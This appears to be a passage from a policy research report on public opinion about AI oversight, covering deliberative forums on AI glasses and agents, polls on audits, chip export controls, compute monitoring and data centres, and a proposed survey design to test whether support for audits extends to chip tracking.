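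Support for the proposal to let governments decide rose by 7.3 points, which is more than the margin of error of about 5.5 points for a single percentage in a sample of 319. But the average score hardly changed, and the share with no opinion fell by 7.4 points. Much of the new support may have come from people who formed a view for the first time, rather than from people who changed their minds.

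Some participants must have changed their minds about the proposal to have no rules in public. Opposition rose by 16.6 percentage points, but only 8.3 per cent of participants had begun without an opinion. Even if all of them ended up opposed, at least another 8.3 per cent of participants moved to opposition from support or from the middle. The true share may be much higher, but it can't be calculated from the published totals.

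After the discussion, 64.5 per cent opposed having no rules, but only 38.9 per cent wanted governments to decide how people use the glasses. Participants rated each proposal separately and could support several, and most thought people should decide for themselves on the basis of social norms. Participants distrusted the government's motives and competence and doubted that it could enforce rules. Pollsters therefore cannot assume that people who oppose having no rules for AI want the government to intervene. The comparison is limited because glasses belong to individual users, and people might want the government to be more involved in overseeing a company's data centre.

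Shifts of five or six points on one question in this forum may mean very little. One proposal was that glasses should work out what to record but ask the user's permission first. Support rose from 41.3 to 46.0 per cent when the question was about the present, but fell from 46.9 to 40.5 per cent when participants imagined a future ten years away in which many people wore such glasses. Neither change in the average score was statistically significant.

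Groups also differed in ways the averages don't show. Before the discussion, people from cities, suburbs and rural areas differed significantly on ten proposals, and afterwards on only two. People with different levels of education differed significantly on one proposal before the discussion and seven afterwards. Where people lived seems to have mattered less after the discussion, while education may have mattered more. The evidence for either trend is weak, because no comparison between two individual groups was significant.

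The control group was similar to the participants in age, sex, education and place of residence, and it began with similar views on all but two proposals. The lab does not report how the control group's views changed, so readers can't separate the effect of deliberation from other influences on the figures in the table. For example, some people may have formed an opinion because they had already answered the questions once.

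The lab concludes that deliberation clarified definitions without necessarily improving participants' understanding of how AI works. The share who could identify a correct description of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, rose from 51.2 to 78.7 per cent. The share who knew how AI models learn rose from 40.0 to 47.2 per cent, and the share who could say what kind of data large language models use rose only from 12.0 to 13.4 per cent.

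That result matters for proposals such as training-data disclosure, because most participants still couldn't have said what a developer would disclose. However, the briefing was about glasses, and one on training data might have taught them more. People can also decide that AI should be tested without understanding how it works, as they can with drugs.

### Forums on chatbots and AI agents

Companies have been involved in several of the largest deliberations on AI. *Big Tech Driven Deliberative Projects*, by Malkin and Alnemr, examines projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. Stanford's series of deliberations with Meta first covered generative AI in 2023, when 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed chatbots. They met in 166 small groups, and each country had a control group, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*.

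Two of the questions at that forum were whether chatbots should use a person's past conversations to improve the service and whether they should use the person's online activity to personalise their replies. People who used AI and people who didn't held more similar views after the forum than before it.

Users' oversight of *AI agents*, systems that plan and carry out tasks on a user's behalf, was a central subject at a separate Industry-Wide Forum of 503 people in the United States and India in November 2025. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part in the project. The Stanford Freeman Spogli Institute's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses with safeguards for privacy or user control, such as having to approve an action before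 the agent completed it.

Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that participants consistently prioritized being told when they were dealing with an agent. Neither account gives percentages, so it is unclear how large the majorities were or how much the discussion changed them.

People in the European studies set similar conditions for surveillance and the use of health records, and they too accepted a risky use more readily when they knew who would control it. But "human oversight" at this forum meant that a user could stop an agent from, for example, making a payment. A user who approves every payment still can't find out whether the developer tested the agent properly, so people might want audits as well, or they might accept this control as a substitute.

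The companies' part in the forums affected the agenda. The guiding questions at the Industry-Wide Forum were how people should use AI agents and where users saw the most value in them. These questions are useful to a company designing a product, but a regulator might have started by asking whether inspectors should examine the company. Meta receives the survey results and the main themes of the small-group discussions from its forums, and works with teams across the company to apply them.

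Stanford's report on AI glasses also compares how participants in three years of Meta forums viewed AI's effect on their lives. The share who thought the effect was positive rose during the forum in all ten comparisons, which cover nine countries. The increases ranged from 1.1 percentage points in South Africa to 11.8 in Turkey. One possible explanation is that people find technology less threatening once they know more about it. Another is that forums organised with an AI company present its products too favourably.

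### How large and how lasting the changes are

The best-known results from Deliberative Polls show large changes of opinion. In September 2019, 523 Americans met in Dallas at America in One Room to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Bzdek (2026) reports in *Can deliberation save democracy?* that support among Republicans for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn child a government-funded bond fell from 62 to 21 per cent after they considered its cost.

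The two parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals that had divided them most, and significantly on 19. Some narrowing would have been likely even without a discussion, because when researchers select the widest gaps in a survey, chance will have exaggerated a few of them. Those gaps tend to shrink when people answer again, but this effect can't account for drops of about 40 points.

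Changes this large are far from typical. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) collects results on 65 proposals from four American Deliberative Polls held between 2019 and 2023, including the one in Dallas. Across these proposals, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the standard deviation of opinion fell by 0.13 points. These figures measure how much closer people moved to one another, not how far a whole group moved. The paper also leaves out subjects such as immigration, on which the relevant facts had changed since the poll, so it excludes some of the largest swings.

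The results on AI glasses give a rough idea of how far group averages move. Scores for the 27 proposals about recording and rules moved by an average of 0.44 points, up or down. Twelve of the changes were statistically significant, and three were larger than one point. Support fell most for having no rules in public, by 11.5 points.

If support for audits fell by as much after a deliberation, the 78 per cent in the 2025 Maryland survey would become about 66 per cent. That survey had already briefed respondents, so its figure might already reflect some of the effect of new information. But a deliberation that made the costs of audits vivid could have a much larger effect than the forum on glasses did. The bond proposal lost two-thirds of its Democratic supporters when they examined the costs, and the Maryland respondents read no arguments about the costs of audits in particular.

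Party differences give less reason to expect a large shift. Deliberation often brings Democrats and Republicans closer together, but they were already only four points apart on audits in 2025. Independents have more room to change, since their support was at least 13 points lower than either party's.

Hewitt and colleagues also ran an experiment that helps to separate the effect of information from that of meeting other people. They had 4,088 Americans talk to AI chatbots, most about a subject from the Deliberative Polls and the rest about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44 per cent of the people who had them said the chatbot had changed their views. An individual's score on a proposal moved by an average of 0.94 points on general political questions and 1.30 points on AI questions. These averages count movement in either direction, so opposite shifts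 do not cancel out.

The chatbots did not bring people's opinions closer together. The gap between the parties stayed about the same, and the spread of opinion grew by about 0.1 points, although the difference from the control group could be due to chance. Information alone therefore probably doesn't explain why participants converge in Deliberative Polls. Hearing from people on the other side may make them more moderate, or they may give way to the group because disagreeing with it is uncomfortable. Either would narrow the spread of opinion, so measuring the spread can't show which one happened.

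The lab surveyed participants in the forum on glasses before and after the event but reports no later survey, so its results don't show whether any changes in opinion lasted. To measure that, researchers would have to question participants and the control group again several months later. If the two groups' opinions had become similar again, the effect of the discussion would have worn off. If both groups had shifted by the same amount, outside events would be the more likely cause.

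A forum's results can become outdated even if its participants keep their opinions. At the 2023 Meta forum, 49.8 per cent of American participants thought AI had a positive effect on their lives before their discussions, and 54.4 per cent did afterwards. At the 2025 forum, the figures were 38.2 and 47.2 per cent, so participants were less positive after discussion in 2025 than before it in 2023. The samples and subjects differed, but the share who were positive beforehand fell by 11.6 points between the forums, more than it rose during discussion at either one. Hewitt and colleagues expect that many of their questions will soon need new polls.

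### What citizens could decide

Small panels can produce recommendations even if they do not measure how opinions change. In the United Kingdom, the campaign group Connected by Data convened about a dozen members of the public as the People's Panel on AI in the autumn of 2023, when the government held its AI Safety Summit. The members attended talks, questioned specialists and wrote seven recommendations. The ones closest to oversight were for a global body to govern AI, a British system of governance with citizens at its centre, and transparency. Others covered topics such as public understanding and help for workers.

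The panel met before the AI laws and security incidents of the past three years, so it is mainly of historical interest. Its recommendations were general principles and did not cover what an auditor may read or when an inspector may enter a building.

Some supporters of citizens' assemblies think that citizens should consider these questions about limits and leave technical investigations to specialists. An assembly could decide, for example, whether inspectors may open usage logs without a court order, how long an agency may keep the names of cloud customers, and how serious a risk must be before officials can halt a training run. The answers depend on how people weigh safety against privacy and state power, and engineers have no special authority on that.

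Finding out whether a set of logs reveals a hidden training run takes technical skill and may have to be done within hours, while an assembly usually meets over weeks or months. The evidence might also include an unpatched security flaw, which would be dangerous to share with a large group. Under this proposal, officials would respond to an emergency at once, within limits citizens had set beforehand, and an assembly could later examine whether they had kept to those limits.

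The test results from the forum on glasses support this division of labour. Participants who could not say what data a language model uses would struggle to interpret a developer's records, but they could easily explain why they wanted to control when a camera recorded them.

Values and technical facts are harder to separate in practice. An assembly might forbid inspectors to read usage logs because it believes that counting chips is enough. If inspectors can't tell from a chip count what a data centre is computing, the ban would make inspections much less useful, and the members might have chosen differently had they known. Experts who explain what is technically possible therefore have a lot of influence over decisions that are supposed to belong to citizens. One solution is to make the limits conditional, so that a judge could open the logs if a chip count left a specific question unanswered.

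### Whether organisers steer the result

Critics of deliberation can argue that whoever writes the briefing largely determines the outcome. Participants who have never thought about AI audits depend on the organisers to provide the facts and arguments and to choose the experts. Even a briefing in which every statement is accurate might describe a chatbot's harm to a child in detail and mention the cost of compliance in half a sentence. Hewitt and colleagues defend Deliberative Polls as a legitimate way of changing people's minds, but accept that experts have to choose the information and that no process is entirely free of bias.

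The agenda can steer a discussion even if the briefing is fair. Participants at the forum on glasses could say whether governments, companies or users should decide how people use the product, but those questions didn't let them call for an auditor to inspect how the manufacturer handles recordings. Likewise, none of the 65 proposals in DeliberationBench concerns audits of developers, although more than half are about chatbots.

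Sponsors may also have aims other than measuring opinion accurately. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026), who works at IBM and has held policy posts at other technology companies, argues that public consultation can bring AI into line with society's expectations, ease anxiety about it and encourage people to adopt it. Greater public confidence would be justified if a company listened and its AI became safer as a result. But a consultation could also ease anxiety and encourage adoption merely by reassuring people, so a sponsor with those aims has less reason to insist on a critical briefing.

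Organisers reply that they take precautions. An advisory committee vetted the materials for the forum on glasses, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Collective Intelligence Project and several academics vetted those for the Industry-Wide Forum. Participants in both events could question experts, and those at the forum on glasses chose their questions together, so they could ask about topics the briefing had left out. Of the participants in the forum on glasses, 87 per cent rated it valuable, but 20 per cent agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

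A better defence is that participants became much more hostile to glasses that start recording on their own, which would be unlikely if Meta had steered them towards whatever suits a maker of AI glasses. They also turned against having no rules in public settings, and support for letting companies decide stayed below a quarter there. In workplaces and schools that support rose from 23.0 to 34.1 per cent, but about half of participants remained opposed.

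The experiment with chatbots also provides an indirect check. Its participants did not receive Stanford's briefing, yet the average changes on the 65 proposals tended to go in the same direction as those in the Deliberative Polls. People who had talked to a chatbot about travel showed no such pattern. This makes it less likely that the polls' results came only from how the organisers selected the facts. It doesn't rule out a bias that the chatbots and the briefings share, since both may draw on the same experts and publications.

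In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI developers and national governments. Independence would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but the organiser would still have to decide which experts to invite. Stanford has announced a second Industry-Wide Forum for 2026 with more companies.

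Organisers could test the objection by randomly assigning participants to briefings from rival teams, one chosen by AI developers and the other by their critics. The paired English juries on health records couldn't provide this test because both heard from the same witnesses. If groups given rival briefings on audits reached similar conclusions, it would be hard to argue that the organisers had produced them. If the groups disagreed, the size of the gap would show how much a "considered opinion" depends on who gives the briefing.

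## Whether support for audits extends to monitoring compute

Someone who wants an AI developer audited may still object if officials track the company's chips or read its cloud provider's customer records. A deliberative process could show whether support for audits extends that far, but apparently none has covered compute monitoring. The large ones on AI dealt with Colorado's AI law, AI glasses, chatbots and agents, and the British People's Panel kept to general principles. A small local panel may have discussed chips without attracting notice.

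That leaves ordinary polls. Few of them mention compute, and most of those that do are about China.

### What pollsters have asked

The AI Policy Institute asked 1,053 respondents from web panels whether the United States should restrict Chinese companies' access to American cloud compute. *AIPI Survey* reports the results and gives the date as 3 May, without a year. The year was probably 2024, because the institute was publishing only its third poll in September 2023 and it weighted this one to the results of the 2020 election.

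Respondents first read the case for restricting Chinese companies' access to cloud compute, which was that these companies could get round the export controls on chips by buying compute through Google or Amazon. They then read two objections, that a restriction might speed up chip manufacturing in China and that it would damage business relations. When asked "Should we restrict Chinese companies' access to cloud compute?", 61 per cent said yes, 10 per cent said no and 30 per cent didn't know.

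YouGov had polled 1,118 voters on the same subject for the AI Policy Institute from 2 to 6 September 2023. In that poll, 73 per cent wanted to restrict access, according to the institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*. The 12-point gap between the two results is weak evidence that support fell, because the polls used different panels and the press release for the earlier one paraphrases the question.

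The closest thing to a poll on domestic compute monitoring is the AI Policy Institute's *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations Support President Biden's*, which surveyed 1,132 registered voters just after President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Seventy-one per cent thought that testing and monitoring of "large, powerful AI training runs" was important and should be strengthened, while 10 per cent thought such requirements unduly restricted companies. One of the order's most popular provisions would stop companies from training powerful models without Americans' knowledge.

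Of these polls, only this one asked about a policy under which the government would have monitored American developers. But it combined testing with monitoring, so people who wanted models tested but disliked reports to the government could not say so. Neither of the two reported answers would have fitted someone content with the order as it stood.

The most recent question was about the Chip Security Act. On 18 June 2026 the AI Policy Institute told 1,023 likely voters that the bill would make exporters of advanced AI chips "add checks" and report any signs of shipments to "banned countries or users", then asked whether they supported or opposed it. Sixty per cent supported the bill and 15 per cent opposed it (*Export Control Toplines*, 2026). The table shows these results beside those for a question on export controls from the institute's longer survey that month. The last column is 100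 per cent minus the other two, and may be off by a point because of rounding.

| Date | Respondents | Proposal | For | Against | Neither or not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1,118 | Restrict Chinese access to US cloud compute | 73 | 9 | 18 |
| Late 2023 | 1,132 | Strengthen testing and monitoring of large training runs | 71 | 10 | 19 |
| May, probably 2024 | 1,053 | Restrict Chinese access to US cloud compute | 61 | 10 | 30 |
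| June 2026 | 1,007 | Limit the sharing of AI software and hardware with adversaries | 64 | 16 | 19 |
| June 2026 | 1,023 | Chip Security Act | 60 | 15 | 24 |

The same advocacy group commissioned all five polls. In its 2023 release, the group described its mission as conveying how Americans feel about AI and pressuring lawmakers to act.

The poll's best-known figure, the 86 per cent who want a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, does not necessarily show support for controls on compute, because the question did not specify how the switch would work. The AI Policy Institute explains that it could work through the hardware, for example by licensing access to chips, or through a data centre's power supply. It could also work through the model itself.

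No poll seems to have covered know-your-customer rules or inspectors entering American data centres, or given respondents a compute threshold to judge. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* lists four ways to make compute more visible to governments. Officials could estimate developers' capabilities from public information, require reports of training compute, keep an international registry of AI chips, or monitor what chips are doing in ways that protect privacy. Of these, pollsters have asked only about something close to required reports of training compute.

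### Agreements between countries

An international agreement on AI would need a way to check that each country complies. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), inspectors could visit declared data centres, confirm that their total computing power is below the agreed limit and examine the records of large training runs. Polls on international cooperation almost never mention such checks. The exception is the Program for Public Consultation's 2024 question on an international agency. Its briefing described inspections of large AI projects but did not mention chips.

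Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, polled Republican voters while the White House was considering an executive order on AI oversight. Rocco, in *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals*, reports that 77 per cent supported President Trump negotiating a set of rules on AI directly with China. The release does not mention a question about whether Chinese inspectors could then visit American data centres, which would presumably matter to many of these supporters.

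Even governments can approve a treaty long before they approve inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency agreed on its model terms for inspections only in the early 1970s, 13 years after its founding, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

A conjoint experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, is the best evidence on whether people want international AI rules. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Overall, people preferred international rules, but only by about 3 percentage points, compared with 12 points for safety over innovation. Americans had no clear preference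 between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. International rules therefore had the least appeal in the two countries whose data centres matter most to an agreement on compute, even though the proposals didn't mention foreign inspectors.

One older question did link an international measure to compute. In a 2023 supplement to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey, 64 per cent of Americans supported a global ban on data centres large enough to train AI systems smarter than humans. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which uses the same data, gives the sample as 1,099 people, recruited to match the census on age, education, income and other traits. The 64 per cent figure may overstate support. In the same survey, 71 per cent supported government regulation that slows AI development, but when asked about opposition,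 37 per cent opposed it. These figures add up to 108, so some of the agreement came from the wording of the questions. The result also isn't direct evidence of support for monitoring, because a respondent could easily favour a ban without thinking of the inspectors needed to enforce it.

### Keeping chips from China

Restricting chip exports is different from monitoring how chips are used, but the two often go together in practice. Google can't refuse Chinese customers without finding out which customers are Chinese, so it would have to check Americans' identities too. The cloud question did not mention these checks, so the 61 per cent approved a restriction without considering what was needed to enforce it.

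The party breakdown suggests that respondents were thinking about national security. Democrats and Republicans support safety tests and reviews at similar rates, but Republicans are clearly more supportive of measures on chips and exports. The table shows the percentage in favour in the institute's 2024 and 2026 polls.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill requiring safety tests before release | 72 | 72 | 0 |
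| Formal safety review before release | 64 | 66 | 2 |
| Chip Security Act | 57 | 68 | 11 |
| Limits on sharing AI software and hardware with adversaries | 61 | 72 | 11 |
| MATCH Act (allies to match US rules on chipmaking equipment for China) | 59 | 77 | 18 |
| Restriction of Chinese access to cloud compute | 49 | 76 | 27 |

Government testing of AI models for national security risks complicates this pattern, because support for it had a 9-point gap between the parties. Mentioning security may be enough to divide them a little, even when a question is about domestic oversight. Still, the gap on the Chip Security Act was the same as on export controls, while the parties supported safety tests almost equally. Daniel Colson, the AI Policy Institute's director, likewise concludes in the institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) that voters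 understand advanced chips "primarily as a national security concern".

The description of the bill also left out its most contentious part, periodic checks of a chip's location, which the Washington think tank CSIS mentions in *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Respondents read only that companies would "add checks". They weren't told of the objection in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that a government mandate to track chips would look like growing state control and raise doubts about privacy. Nor were they told that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill's text rules out requiring a kill switch.

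Twenty-four per cent of people were unsure about the Chip Security Act, compared with 16 per cent for the bill on safety tests a week earlier. Leaving out the unsure, support was 80 per cent for the chip bill (60 out of 75) and about 85 per cent for the tests (71 out of 84). Most of the difference between the two headline figures therefore comes from uncertainty rather than opposition. This is encouraging for advocates of compute monitoring only if the undecided would divide like everyone else, which can't be assumed because they had heard no arguments and are the people most likely to be moved by one.

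### Opposition to data centres

The share of American adults who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49 to 61 per cent between the two Annenberg surveys of 2026. Strong opposition grew from 31 to 44 per cent, which accounts for the whole increase. In the first survey, 21 per cent supported construction, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026).

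This result doesn't reliably show that people want tighter control of compute, or that they are hostile enough to data centres to oppose inspectors too. The question was about construction, and an inspection law would not change how many data centres there are. Someone who would refuse a new data centre might want inspectors in the existing ones or might never have thought about it, and the same is true of someone who would welcome a new one for the tax revenue.

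People's reasons for opposing data center construction are mostly unrelated to how developers use the compute. RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* reports a Gallup finding that, among Americans concerned about construction in their area, 50 per cent mentioned the drain on resources, including 18 per cent who mentioned water. Inspecting training runs would not reduce the water that data centers use.

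Differences by age suggest that opposing data centres and wanting oversight are different attitudes. Opposition to local data centres is highest among adults under 30, at 70 per cent, and falls to 57 per cent among those aged 65 and over, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, however, only 50 per cent of voters aged 18 to 34 preferred required government review of powerful models to voluntary review, compared with 65 per cent of all voters. The two surveys used different samples and age bands, but the contrast is large.

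Opposition to a local data centre also varies little with AI use. It was 64 per cent among people who had not used AI in the past month and 60 per cent among heavy users, although heavy users were far more optimistic about AI's effect on the country.

Support for building data centres also varies by country. A Public First poll in 15 countries found that 26 per cent of Americans, about 30 per cent of British, French and German voters, and 74 per cent of Nigerians supported building more AI data centres, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Americans Really Don't Want New AI Data Centers, Poll Suggests*. Nigerians may well expect a data centre to bring investment and jobs, and their answer doesn't show whether they would support inspections of one.

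One set of questions, from the AI Policy Institute, did connect data centres with rules. Given a choice between local data centres with "AI guardrails" and local data centres without AI-specific regulation, 73 per cent of respondents chose guardrails and 6 per cent chose no regulation. When the alternative was a local ban, 47 per cent chose guardrails and 38 per cent chose the ban, with Democrats evenly split. But the guardrails applied to the AI systems, not to the building or its chips. They could include safety requirements, transparency rules and help for displaced workers, and the list did not mention inspections. Some respondents may have chosen them for the job retraining.

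### Reasons to expect support for both

There is so little direct evidence on compute monitoring that any case for public support has to rest on the results on audits. That argument has some force, because both measures are outside checks on a few very powerful companies that Americans distrust. In September 2023 the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2023), a university policy centre, surveyed 1,006 adults and asked half of them a question that named Amazon, Google, Facebook and Microsoft as the dominant firms in AI. Seventy-five per cent of those asked thought big tech companies had too much power over AI. Three of the four companies also rent out compute, so people who want a check on them as developers might also want one on them as cloud providers.

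The burden could also be limited to the largest users. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recommends that any data-centre inspections focus only on the largest clusters and protect trade secrets. A reporting duty with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would not affect a typical start-up or university laboratory. Citizens at the European summits preferred surveillance with specific targets, and a rule that covered only a handful of giant companies would come close to that.

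Audits may depend on compute monitoring. Illinois developers work out for themselves whether they have crossed the compute threshold for an audit, so officials could miss a company that should have an auditor but doesn't if they don't monitor compute. People who want the audits to work therefore have a reason to accept some monitoring.

People do not always accept the means to an end they want. In Fathom's survey, most Americans wanted to slow the development of artificial general intelligence, but only a third supported international cooperation that meant ceding US control. Before concluding that support for audits extends to monitoring compute, it would help to know whether the same people support both. The YouGov poll of September 2023 allows a rough check. In that poll, 64 per cent of respondents supported a government organisation to audit AI and 73 per cent wanted to restrict Chinese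 access to cloud compute, so at least 37 per cent must have favoured both (64 + 73 − 100). But the second proposal was about China, so even if everyone who supported audits also supported it, that would not show that they wanted American developers monitored.

### Where compute differs from audits

Audits examine companies that build AI, but compute rules can also affect people who have nothing to do with it. A film studio that renders animation or a laboratory that models the climate may rent thousands of processors, and a know-your-customer rule with a low threshold would require their cloud provider to verify their identity. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls compute governance "a blunt instrument" and argues for rules that exclude the vast majority of computing, which is not used for industrial-scale AI. It treats the question of which chips and clusters to cover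 as unsolved.

The promise to cover only the largest users depends on two other open questions in the same paper. The first is how efficiently developers could train a model on many small clusters instead of a single large one. If they could do it with little loss of efficiency, officials would have to either let the largest projects fall below the threshold or lower it, which would bring in the universities and small companies. The second is whether anyone can reliably tell from a processor's activity if it is training a model, running one or doing something unrelated to AI. An inspector who can't tell will want to see the logs. In either case, the rule could become broader than the one citizens approved.

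Unlike an annual audit, compute monitoring can also be continuous. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* treats periodic inspections and continuous monitoring of a facility as separate options, and a chip that answers location checks could in principle report every hour. It is unknown whether citizens would mind continuous monitoring of processors in a warehouse. They might regard it as no worse than an electricity meter, but participants in the European summits were uneasy about surveillance without a reason to suspect anyone, and the word "tracking" has unpleasant associations.

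Technical thresholds are the other difficulty. Most people have some idea of what an auditor does from banking or taxes, but hardly anyone can say whether a reporting duty should start at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. The second number is ten times the first, so the ten thousand chips of the earlier example would take about 116 days to reach it, compared with about 12 days for the first. If a pollster explained the thresholds that way, respondents might have a view on whether a 12-day project is big enough to report. Without an explanation, they would be judging the word "threshold". A short explanation may not be enough either, since most participants in the forum on AI glasses could not say what data a language model uses even after a briefing.

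Because of these differences, support for audits is a better guide to public support for some compute measures than for others. The inference is fairly strong for reports of very large training runs, which involve the same developers and reveal less than an audit. Three-quarters of the Maryland respondents also accepted disclosure of training data, which reveals more than such reports. The inference is weaker for data-centre inspections, because the inspector enters a building that may also hold other customers' work. It is little better than a guess for know-your-customer rules and chip tracking, because know-your-customer rules would burden people who build no AI and the evidence on chip tracking is almost entirely about smuggling to China.

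Companies will probably emphasize these differences. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Support for monitoring chips could fall quickly when people first hear such an argument, so a useful study would have to include one.

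### A study that could answer the question

Researchers could randomly assign each respondent to one of six groups. Each group would read one of three proposals, with or without a statement of how it would reduce privacy. The wording might be as follows.

| Proposal | What every respondent in the group reads | What half of them also read |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Each year an independent auditor would check whether companies that train the largest AI models follow their safety plans. | The auditor could see confidential information about the company and its users. |
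| Threshold reporting | Companies would have to tell the government whenever they train an AI model that needs thousands of advanced chips for months. | The government would learn about confidential projects before they were public. |
| Chip tracking | Advanced AI chips in American data centres would have to report their location to the government at regular intervals. | The government would have a continuing record of where companies keep their equipment. |

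The same government body should receive the findings in every version, because otherwise differences in support could reflect opinions of the body rather than of the measure. No version should mention China. Everyone would get the same short briefing, one argument for the proposal, one argument against it that did not involve privacy, and a "not sure" option. Each person would judge only one proposal, so nobody could repeat an answer they had just given about another, as respondents may have done in the Maryland surveys.

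The privacy drawbacks are a problem because they differ in severity as well as subject. If support fell further for audits than for chip tracking, that might be because people care more about users' data than about the location of equipment. Researchers could instead give all three groups the same sentence, such as a warning that officials might learn confidential information. This would make the comparison cleaner but would exaggerate the privacy drawbacks of threshold reports. Wording specific to each measure is probably better for a legislator, who has to choose between real measures with different drawbacks.

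The number of people needed depends on the smallest change worth detecting. Suppose 75 per cent support a proposal without the privacy cost and 70 per cent with it. For a comparison of two groups of equal size, the number in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two levels of support. The figure 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent significance level, which means a 5 per cent risk of announcing a difference when there is none. The figure 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent *power*, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With the numbers filled in:

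*n* = 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.21) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,247

Each of the six groups needs about 1,250 people, or about 7,500 in total. A typical poll of 1,000 would have only 167 people in each group and could reliably detect a fall in support of about 14 points, from 75 to 61 per cent. Smaller falls would usually go undetected.

Those figures assume a simple random sample, but online samples need weighting, which makes their estimates less precise. The institute states a margin of error of 3.9 points for its 1,023 respondents on the Chip Security Act, the same as for a simple random sample of about 630 people. A study with similar weighting would need about 2,000 people in each group instead of 1,250.

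Researchers would need still more people to show that a privacy drawback lowers support for chip tracking more than it lowers support for audits, because that comparison combines the chance error from four groups. If the drawback lowered support for chip tracking from 75 to 70 per cent and left audits at 75, they would need about 2,400 people in each group, or some 14,500 altogether. Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed almost that many, but across seven countries. With 1,250 people in each group, the study could reliably detect a difference between the two effects only if it was about 7 points or more.

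If audits and chip tracking each had 75 per cent support in the groups that were shown no privacy drawback, the margin of error for the difference would be about 3.4 points with 1,250 people in each group. Researchers could then fairly report that support extends to chip tracking, within that margin.

It would be worth paying for a seventh group to judge a rule with no plausible benefit, such as requiring AI companies to report the colour of their server cabinets to the government. If half the group supported that rule, the 75 per cent support for chip tracking would be much less impressive.

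## Whom citizens trust to inspect

Public support for auditing AI developers may depend on who the auditor would be. The main candidates are a national government, independent private auditors, an international body, a partnership between government and industry, and the companies themselves. Independent experts usually rank first when American pollsters include them among the choices. But pollsters have mostly asked who should regulate, manage or lead AI, and people might choose someone else to inspect it.

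### The case for each candidate

A government can compel a company to open its records, and it can fine the company or stop a release. Voters can also remove the politicians in charge. In June 2026 Verasight asked who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety. Forty-nine per cent chose the government and 15 per cent the companies.

One objection is that officials may use inspections for political ends, and trust in officials seems to depend on who is in power. By February 2026 Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). The party more supportive of tests and audits also changed between the two Maryland surveys. This dependence is a weakness because an inspectorate has to outlast several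 administrations.

Independent private auditors can have technical expertise without answering to politicians or selling AI. Fathom campaigns for expert-led bodies of this kind, which it describes in *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)*. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, says the public wants "independent experts at the center of oversight rather than companies policing themselves". Private auditors can enter a building only if the law or the developer lets them, and somebody has to pay them.

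The argument for an international body is that countries competing to attract AI companies have a reason to weaken their rules, and developers can move to wherever the rules are weakest. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) describes a possible agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could keep a register of approved operators and inspect the facilities where developers train models. The main obstacle is national control, which reduced support for international cooperation by more than a quarter in Fathom's survey.

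A public-private partnership would combine the state's authority with the companies' expertise, but it would also give the inspected companies a share in running the inspection. Balara reports that in the May 2026 Fox News poll, 54 per cent of voters said the tech industry should have a great deal of responsibility for AI, and 51 per cent said the same of the federal government. At least 5 per cent must have said it of both, but the two groups could be largely different people.

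Few people would give AI companies the final say, although the companies know their own systems best and can test a model long before outsiders see it. Only 15 per cent of Verasight's respondents would do so, even though the question described companies as understanding the technology "better than regulators". Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer* reports that, in Anthropic's own survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, also only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

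### Who should test and who should regulate

Gallup asked the question closest to one about audits. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 72 per cent of Americans thought independent experts should test AI systems before release, 48 per cent thought the government should, and 37 per cent thought each company should. Respondents could evidently choose more than one answer, so at least 20 per cent wanted both independent experts and the government to test them (72 + 48 − 100).

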